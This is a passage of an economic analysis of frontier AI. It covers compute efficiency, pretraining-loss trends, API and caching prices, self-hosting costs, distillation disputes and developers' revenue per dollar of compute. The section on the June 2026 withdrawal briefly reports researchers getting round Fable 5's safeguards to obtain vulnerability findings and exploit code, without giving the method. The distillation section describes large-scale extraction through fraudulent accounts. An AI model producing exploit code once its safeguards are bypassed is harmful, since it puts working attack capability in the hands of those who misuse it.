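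The choice of rate makes an enormous difference within two years. Suppose a capability first took a training run of 10^25 FLOP:

| Annual fall in compute | Compute needed two years later |
|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP |

Better training data may account for more of the improvement than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training methods and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. At 10^19 FLOP per model, switching to the newer data improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching to the newer methods was equivalent to using 3.7 times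 the compute. The 2019 dataset held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens, whereas the later ones drew on the whole web and used trained filters to choose the most useful text.

The two gains were mostly independent. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

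One reason for the low figure may be that the models were tiny. Hans Gundlach and other MIT researchers examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work implied that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. From the literature, they could attribute less than another tenfold to other innovations.

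Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. By including this effect, the researchers could explain a roughly 6,900-fold gain at the largest scale. Progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed.

The scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose the reducible loss falls as 1/C^p with an old method and as 1/C^q with a new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The new method's advantage, meaning how many times more compute the old one needs for the same loss, then grows with scale:

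advantage ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

If p is 0.15 and q is 0.18, the advantage grows by a factor of 1.6 with every tenfold increase in compute. A method equivalent to doubling the compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP would be equivalent to multiplying it by 32 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A university group and a large laboratory could therefore get very different savings from the same method.

This makes catching up harder for a small developer than the headline rates suggest. It can't get the full benefit of published methods until it can afford large runs, and its small experiments may not show which methods are worth using. Patel and Han similarly argue that much of the research on model design helped mainly by letting developers use more compute, because it stopped large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Better data is more promising for a small developer, because careful filtering probably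 helps small models more than large ones, though downloading an open-weight model is even cheaper.

Magic, a company building coding models, claims to have come much closer to the leaders by training more efficiently. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company's method is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models (models that have only been pretrained). A run of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, costing about $500,000, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on private code with 1/61 of the compute. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every open base model Magic tested.

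These are Magic's own results for a model it had not released, and the multiplier depends heavily on the type of text. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic reports a 21-fold advantage on mathematics papers and a 127-fold advantage on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Open-weight models have also improved. Magic reports a 31-fold advantage over Kimi K2 on private code, but it estimates that the newer Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which would cut the advantage to about 12-fold.

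A model can match another's loss without matching its abilities. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's $500,000 model solved 31% of a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which presumably had far more of that training, solved 65%. Magic's $4 million model solved 72%.

Magic's account supports the idea that scale matters. The company found that many changes that improve tiny models don't help big ones, so it tests each idea on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute. Its gains came from tens of changes whose effects multiplied. A competitor would need enough chips to repeat that testing, as well as the money for the final run.

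### OpenAI's loss record

The best evidence on the leaders' own progress is the record OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, acknowledged that the record would show competitors where the company stood, but he hoped developers could use loss to set shared safety limits.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. It fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

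A loss that falls seven times faster doesn't mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster. To estimate efficiency, we first have to ask how much extra compute the old methods would have needed for the same improvement. This is the growth in effective compute, which combines physical compute with the efficiency of the methods. With the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla fit:

growth in effective compute = (old reducible loss / new reducible loss)^(1 / 0.178)

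Dividing by the growth in physical compute then gives the gain in efficiency. The calculation needs the loss floor for OpenAI's code, which nobody outside the company can work out from the record. It also needs the compute behind each model, which OpenAI hasn't published. As an illustration, the table starts from a loss of 0.91, the level of GPT-4, and assumes that physical compute grows fivefold during the faster year:

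| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute, old rate | Growth in effective compute, new rate | Efficiency gain at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5-fold | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 15-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 50-fold | 10-fold |

The same record is therefore consistent with either almost no improvement in methods or a very large one. The exponent is also uncertain, because it comes from models trained on ordinary text and could be different for code.

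The earlier slow growth fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up on delayed pretraining work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results together. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another very large training run on chips that OpenAI hadn't been using for pretraining. If gw is right, much of the acceleration was a one-off, and the rate should slow once OpenAI has cleared the backlog.

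Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the record may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look more sudden. The test sample was also small, and Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Training more heavily on code would lower the loss on code more than it improved the model elsewhere, although Ivanov found that the choice of test text made little difference among open-weight models.

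Anthropic's data partly supports a general acceleration. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR finds this acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

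Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so benchmark scores could keep rising through 2025 while the loss barely moved. Ivanov's results fit this explanation. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). An efficiency estimate based only on pretraining loss may therefore miss about half of the progress.

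### The price of using a model at a fixed level

Customers benefit from cheaper training only indirectly. The price they pay for a given score depends on how much computation the model needs, what that computation costs and how much profit the seller adds. Researchers usually track this price by finding the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date.

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the price of running whole benchmarks and found that it fell much more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. One likely reason for the difference is that Epoch AI compared prices per token, so a reasoning model with cheap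 tokens can look cheap even if it uses ten times as many.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of better methods. They looked only at open models, because many companies can host them and competition keeps profits low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about threefold a year. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's figure for the growth in chip performance per dollar, 49% a year, gives a combined improvement of about 4.5-fold a year.

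Both studies predate the chip shortage of 2026. H100 contract rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If methods improve threefold in a year while the rent of the same chips rises by that much, the cost of serving a given capability falls only 2.2-fold.

For a task that costs $100 today, the three rates in this table lead to very different prices:

| Annual price fall | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it costs $1 |
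|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 | $11 | $3.70 | 4 years 2 months |
| 10-fold | $10 | $1 | $0.10 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | $2 | $0.04 | $0.0008 | 14 months |

The rate in the bottom row is unlikely to last three years, because the steepest falls came over short periods on particular tests. A buyer's total cost would also fall more slowly if a person had to check the result. If checking takes $20 of someone's time, a year at the tenfold rate would cut the total from $120 to $30.

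Falling prices also make misuse cheaper to repeat. Breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. After two years, the same capability would cost about $19 if prices fell threefold a year, or $1.68 if they fell tenfold a year, provided someone were willing to sell it without safeguards.

### Why the leaders' bills still rise

The price of the best model has not fallen steadily. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in 2023, $150 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and $10 for GPT-5 that August. Reasoning models also generate many more tokens per task. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

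Leading developers use their efficiency gains to build better models rather than to make last year's model more cheaply. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, while performance per dollar has improved by only 49% a year, so the cost of a leading run grows about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, if a leading run costs $200 million, one a year later would cost $670 million, and one the year after that almost $2.3 billion. Better methods reduce the cost of a run only if the developer decides to train with less compute. They also make each FLOP more productive, which can be a reason to buy more compute.

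Customers can likewise spend more even as a given task gets cheaper, if they move to longer tasks. In Redwood Research's analysis, a successful AI attempt near a model's time horizon typically cost about 3% as much as a human doing the task. At $120 an hour for the human, that is $18 for a five-hour task and $43 for a twelve-hour one. A company that moves from five-hour tasks to twelve-hour ones will pay more than twice as much per task.

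## What does renting a model through an API buy?

Most people who use a leading model pay its developer, or a cloud company that resells it, to run it for them rather than renting chips themselves. Individuals usually buy a monthly subscription with a cap on use. Businesses and programmers more often pay by the token for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive a reply.

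### From a request to a bill

Input tokens are everything the customer sends, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything the model writes, including reasoning before its final answer. An output token usually costs five times as much as an input token, because a model can process a whole input at once but has to write its output one token at a time.

bill = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

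The prices below, per million tokens, come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* as they stood in late November 2026.

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| Opus 5.5 | | $4 | $20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The two companies charge the same wherever they compete directly. Their previous top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each cost $10 and $50, and each company priced its successor 20% lower. Haiku costs five times as much for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

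Simple jobs are very cheap. Haiku 5.5 would sort a million customer emails by topic for $60, assuming 500 tokens in each email and 20 in each reply. Anthropic charges half price for jobs sent as a batch, which it processes when convenient. OpenAI takes 30% off for background jobs with a two-hour deadline and 40% off for an eight-hour one. Anthropic also offers output up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price.

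### The bill for a long agent task

An agent works through a task by sending a series of requests. The model retains nothing between them, so each request has to include the whole history of the task. Providers make this affordable with prompt caching, which means they store the results of processing the earlier text and charge much less to reuse them. On Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, and each reuse costs 5% of the ordinary price.

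Suppose an agent repairs a large program in 200 steps, starting with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and the computer returns 1,500 tokens of output, such as test results. Each request resends all the earlier text, so the last one contains 418,000 input tokens. The 200 requests together contain 43.8 million input tokens, 99% of which repeat earlier text.

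| Model | Total without caching | New input | Repeated input | Output | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $354.40 | $4.18 | $8.68 | $4.00 | $16.86 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $354.40 | $4.18 | $17.35 | $4.00 | $25.53 |
| Opus 5.5 | $177.20 | $2.09 | $8.68 | $2.00 | $12.77 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $88.60 | $1.05 | $4.34 | $1.00 | $6.38 |

Caching cuts the Opus bill by 93%. It also makes list prices a poor guide to the cost of agents. Fable's list price is twice that of Opus, but the task costs only a third more on Fable, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million repeated tokens for both. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list price as Fable, but the task costs 50% more on Astra, because OpenAI charges $0.40 per million repeated tokens. The table uses the same number of steps and tokens for every model. A better model may need fewer, which could make it the cheapest.

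Pauses can be expensive too. If a test near the end of the task takes six minutes, the five-minute cache expires and Opus has to process about 400,000 tokens again. That costs $2, compared with 8 cents for reusing them from the cache.

### Running an open-weight model on hired chips

A customer can avoid paying per token by renting GPUs and running an open-weight model on them. As *From Hype to ROI* (2026) sets out, the bill is then the number of GPUs times the hourly rent times the hours, however many tokens the customer processes. The cost of a token therefore depends on how busy the chips are:

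cost per million tokens = hourly rent per GPU / (millions of tokens per GPU-hour at full load × utilisation)

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* measures full-load throughput for a leading Chinese open-weight model. With requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, and each user receiving 50 tokens a second, one B200 handled 1,599 tokens a second, or 5.8 million an hour. SemiAnalysis puts the cost at $0.30 per million tokens, assuming a rent of $1.73 an hour. At the late-November market rent of about $9.50, it would be $1.65.

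Sonnet 5.5 costs an average of $2.89 per million tokens for the same mix of input and output. Self-hosting looks cheaper only if the customer has enough work to keep the chips busy. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. That is too much for four B200s, and suppliers generally rent them in servers of eight. A server costs $1,824 a day at the market rent and can process about 1.1 billion tokens a day. The table gives the daily number of tokens at which the rent equals the API bill, with the share of the server's capacity in brackets.

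| API model replaced | API price per million tokens | Break-even at $9.50 an hour | Break-even at $2.60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $11.56 | 158 million (14%) | 43 million (4%) |
| Opus 5.5 | $5.78 | 316 million (29%) | 86 million (8%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2.89 | 631 million (57%) | 173 million (16%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.14 | Never | Never |

The last column uses the highest rent in SemiAnalysis's calculation, which a customer might still be paying under an old contract. To match Sonnet's cost at the market rent, a company would need about 70,000 such requests a day. If it also had to hire an engineer for $200,000 a year to run the server, it would need 91,000. Each row applies only if DeepSeek can do the work as well as the model it replaces, which is least likely when that model is Fable.

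Caching lowers the API price of agent work much further, to about 15 cents per million tokens for Sonnet in the example above. It also lowers costs for self-hosters. On a coding-agent workload, SemiAnalysis measured up to 65,000 tokens a second per GPU, presumably because so much of the input was repeated. The test used GB200 racks, whose chips are of the same generation as the B200. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, that speed would bring the cost to about 4 cents per million tokens.

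Companies that buy hardware instead of renting a model take the risk that API prices will fall. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that $240,000 of GPUs could run the open-weight model Kimi K2 and produce 507 million tokens a month. If those tokens replaced output from Claude Opus 4, at $75 per million, the hardware would pay for itself in about six months, not counting electricity. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million, it would take about two years.

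Customers with less work can pay another company to host an open-weight model. They pay by the token again, but they can change hosts without changing models.

### Why shared machines are cheaper

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how much idle time costs by running Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on two H100s that rent for $13.96 an hour together. At one request a second, a million output tokens cost $15.25, more than Anthropic charges for Sonnet 5.5. At 25 requests a second, they cost $0.87. Each request called for 256 output tokens, so one request a second could use only a small part of the chips' capacity.

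A GPU produces more tokens per second when it serves many users at once. To produce a token, it has to read the parameters it needs from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic for a single user. If 100 users are waiting, it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. The average number of requests in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes, so 25 requests a second that take four seconds each give a batch of 100. Patil surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% take only the model and the number of tokens as inputs, so they can make self-hosting look far cheaper than it is for a small customer with few requests to batch.

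Pooling also smooths out random peaks. Suppose a company has ten requests in progress on average. If they arrive at random, the number in progress has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3. To cover three standard deviations above the average, the company needs capacity for about 20 requests, and on average half of it is idle. A provider with 1,000 such customers has 10,000 requests in progress on average, with a standard deviation of 100. It needs capacity for only 10,300, so on average it uses 97% of its capacity.

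In practice, many customers work at the same hours, so their demand peaks together. Providers can fill some of the quiet time with customers in other time zones and with discounted batch jobs. Putting too many users on one chip also slows everyone down. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, serving each user at 75 tokens a second cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.31 at 200 tokens a second, which helps explain why providers charge extra for fast service. How much of the saving from pooling reaches customers depends on the provider's profit margin.

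### What the customer does not get

A customer who rents a model never receives its parameters, so they can't copy the model or inspect how it works, and they can change it only in ways the provider allows. One such way is fine-tuning, in which the provider trains the model further on the customer's examples. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and customers who already have a fine-tuned model can use it only until OpenAI retires the model it is based on.

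Providers also limit how much a customer can use, whatever the customer is willing to pay. Anthropic sets rate limits in three tiers, and anyone who needs more than the highest tier allows has to negotiate. Prices can change in either direction. Anthropic cancelled a planned rise to $3 and $15 on one of its models, while OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 will go from three to six times the standard price in March 2027.

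Renting a model requires some trust in how the provider handles confidential data. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic by default keeps customers' data from Fable models for 30 days to look for misuse. Some customers can get an exemption, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

Customers also don't always get an answer from the model they chose. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request to Fable 5.2 about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model usually answers instead. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI similarly reserves GPT-6 Cyber for approved users and charges them $20 and $100 per million tokens, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra.

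### Buying answers to train a rival

The main American providers forbid customers from training competing models on their models' output. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, is a standard method that developers use to make small versions of their own models. It can also give a customer, for a fairly small API bill, capability that cost someone else far more to develop.

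Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an average exchange had 2,000 output tokens at $25 per million tokens, the output of 16 million exchanges would have cost $800,000. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

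Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers reached it through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed this traffic with ordinary requests. Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, none of which outsiders can easily check. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, probably too few to explain much of its progress.

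Independent evidence suggests that the practice is common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. Providers have responded by changing the product in ways that also limit honest customers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit a conversation's history because editing it could help them extract the model's reasoning.

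### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would switch both models off for everyone.

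The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. They had got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that every weaker model the company tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same exploit. Others could test this claim, but it comes from the company under investigation.

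The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that export controls had never restricted access to an AI model. Sending a model's parameters abroad fits the ordinary meaning of an export, but API customers never receive them. The law had not traditionally treated foreigners' use of software on American servers as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to make it one. The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers were controlled technology, but that would justify a ban on all foreign users only if the safeguards couldn't block those answers.

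The government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and a large allocation of compute for testing.

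Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days before they lost it for 19, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the direct damage was probably small. The precedent affected OpenAI almost immediately. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the government wanted only approved partners to have GPT-5.6 at first. OpenAI complied, then released the model to the public on 9 July after government testing. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues that the controls created a licensing system in practice. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, makes much the same criticism.

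### Wide access, central control

Almost anyone with a payment card can rent the best models on general sale. A student can run the 200-step task on Fable 5.2 for $17, at the same list price as a bank, without buying a server or training a model. No earlier step in the chain from money to capability is open to such small buyers.

The same arrangement lets one company withdraw a model from everyone at once, whether by its own decision or because a government department writes to it. Paying for tokens therefore doesn't guarantee future access to the model. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

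How much this control matters depends on the alternatives. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a single option after the June order. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. If that is right, a customer who lost access to every American model would fall back about six months in capability, which would matter a great deal for cybersecurity but very little for sorting emails.

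Switching to another American provider offers less protection, since the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in the same month. A customer running an open-weight model doesn't depend on its developer, but still needs chips. Customers who rent chips depend on the company that owns them, and since 19 November some Chinese customers have needed a US licence to rent large numbers of advanced chips.

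## How much revenue does a dollar of compute bring in?

A developer's revenue-to-compute ratio is its revenue divided by its spending on compute and infrastructure in the same period. The ratio combines the last two steps of the chain, from compute to capability and from capability to money.

The best evidence comes from the accounts Anthropic had to publish before it could hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic published them on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and added the third quarter a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

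### Anthropic's ratio by quarter

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Fourth, 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about $3.0 billion | $0.67–0.69 |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
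| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

Some of these figures are calculated from others. Those for early 2025 use the ratios and growth rates that Parekh took from the filing, and those for late 2025 use the ratio in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which the table omits, was $1.38 billion.

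Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew about 31-fold and compute expense about sixfold. Anthropic calls the ratio of revenue to compute expense "compute efficiency", but it can rise for reasons largely unrelated to efficiency. The expense includes compute for training new models, so if a company stopped all research, its ratio would jump until customers left for better models.

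A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the company makes a profit, because it also has to pay salaries and other costs. The ratio at which it breaks even is:

break-even ratio = 1 / (1 − other costs / revenue)

In the second quarter of 2026, costs other than compute took 43% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company needed $1.77 of revenue per dollar of compute to break even. It brought in $2.08 and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it needed $1.82, brought in $1.72 and made an operating loss of $567 million. The non-compute costs that quarter included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have needed about $1.50 to break even.

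Anthropic's far larger net losses, such as $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, are a poor measure of how the business is doing. Most of that sum reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares, and the rise did not cost Anthropic any cash.

The ratio may become harder to interpret because Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips. In the first half of 2026, it rented almost all its compute and spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, so it recorded the cost of compute roughly when it used it. Accountants spread the price of a purchased chip over its working life, so the ratio could change even if Anthropic used the same compute to serve the same customers.

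### What the next dollar of compute earned

Revenue rose by $5.40 billion and compute expense by $4.31 billion from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. Each extra dollar of compute therefore came with $1.25 of extra revenue, well below the average of $1.72. From the first quarter to the second, each extra dollar of compute came with $3.15 of extra revenue.

Some of the extra compute went into research and into models that customers could not yet use, while much of the third quarter's revenue came from models that Anthropic had trained earlier. The $1.25 figure therefore does not show that Anthropic could have earned another $1.25 by spending another dollar. It also depends heavily on timing: dividing the third quarter's extra revenue by the second quarter's extra compute, to allow for a three-month delay, gives $2.50.

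Revenue growth can also cause compute growth, because a company rents more chips when more customers arrive. The return on an extra chip depends on whether anyone is waiting to use it. If Anthropic is turning customers away, a chip that serves them may earn several times its rent, but if it already has spare chips, another one earns nothing until demand grows.

The price of compute also changed. About half of the third quarter's expense, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The managers of one compute supplier, quoted by MBI Deep Dives, also report a large premium on urgent rentals, which typically last up to six months.

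We can estimate how much this mattered by assuming a premium and recalculating the quarter as if Anthropic had paid the long-term price for everything:

| Assumed premium | Extra cost | Ratio at long-term prices | Operating result at long-term prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | $0.58 billion | 1.83 | About zero |
| 25% | $1.0 billion | 1.91 | $0.4 billion profit |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | 2.07 | $1.1 billion profit |
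| 100% | $2.5 billion | 2.30 | $1.9 billion profit |

A 13% premium would account for the whole operating loss, and a 50% premium would account for nearly all of the fall in the ratio since the second quarter. But Anthropic may have rented some expensive short-term compute in the second quarter too, in which case the premium would account for less of the fall.

By Anthropic's preferred measure of profit, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charges, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The adjusted profit still rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. Renting compute at a premium can therefore be sensible even when it lowers revenue per dollar of compute, since the alternative may be to turn away customers who would then go to a rival.

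### Serving customers and paying for research

Whether growth can make a developer profitable depends on its serving margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that customers use. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* explains that growth brings bankruptcy sooner if each customer costs more to serve than they pay, but if each brings in a surplus, enough customers can eventually cover the cost of training the next models.

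Suppose a developer's research and other fixed costs come to $15 billion a year. To cover them, it needs $50 billion of annual revenue if its serving margin is 30%, or $25 billion if the margin is 60%.

The ratios give a lower bound on Anthropic's serving margin. If all of its compute had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have kept 52% of revenue after paying for compute in the second quarter of 2026 and 42% in the third. If half the compute went to research, the margins were 76% and 71%. For comparison, Anthropic had projected a gross margin of about 40% in December 2025.

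People quote very different margins for the same company because they leave out different costs. Anthropic's operating margin in the second quarter was 8%, and its adjusted operating margin was 19%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure. That figure must leave out most of the company's compute, because compute took at least 48% of revenue in every quarter in the table.

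### What OpenAI earned from GPT-5

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tried to work out whether one generation of models had paid for itself. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for each model, so they looked at everything it sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025, and called this the GPT-5 bundle.

Their first estimates, in January 2026, were a gross margin of 48% and an operating margin of −11%, before any research costs. In March they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered the one for marketing, because the earlier marketing figure had included compute for free users. These are the revised figures:

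| GPT-5 bundle | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute | $4 billion |
| Staff who run and sell the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion |

The gross margin is now about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. After other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, with a central margin estimate of −5% and a plausible range of −30% to 10%. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an old agreement, which would have pushed it into a loss.

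Free users explain much of the low gross margin. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying customers. Its revenue was $13.1 billion, so the margin on paying customers alone was around 66%. Compute for free users could count as advertising, since some of them later subscribe, but OpenAI has to pay for it either way.

Research spending turned a modest surplus into a clear loss. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release, and the bundle earned a gross profit of about $2 billion in the four months after it. At that rate, the bundle would have taken ten months to earn back the research spending. Counting four months of research is somewhat arbitrary, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier research contributed to GPT-5, and some of the $5 billion will also benefit later models.

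Over the whole of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about 74 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, counting both inference and the $9 billion of research compute. Anthropic's ratio at the end of that year was slightly lower. The two ratios have since diverged.

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the increase to demand for its newer models and business products. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's account of documents for investors. The $10.9 billion figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay.

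These figures imply adjusted costs of $20.9 billion, so OpenAI brought in 48 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on everything except pay in shares. Anthropic's 15% adjusted margin is equivalent to $1.18 of revenue per dollar of adjusted costs. OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third, but its costs still rose by roughly $4 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

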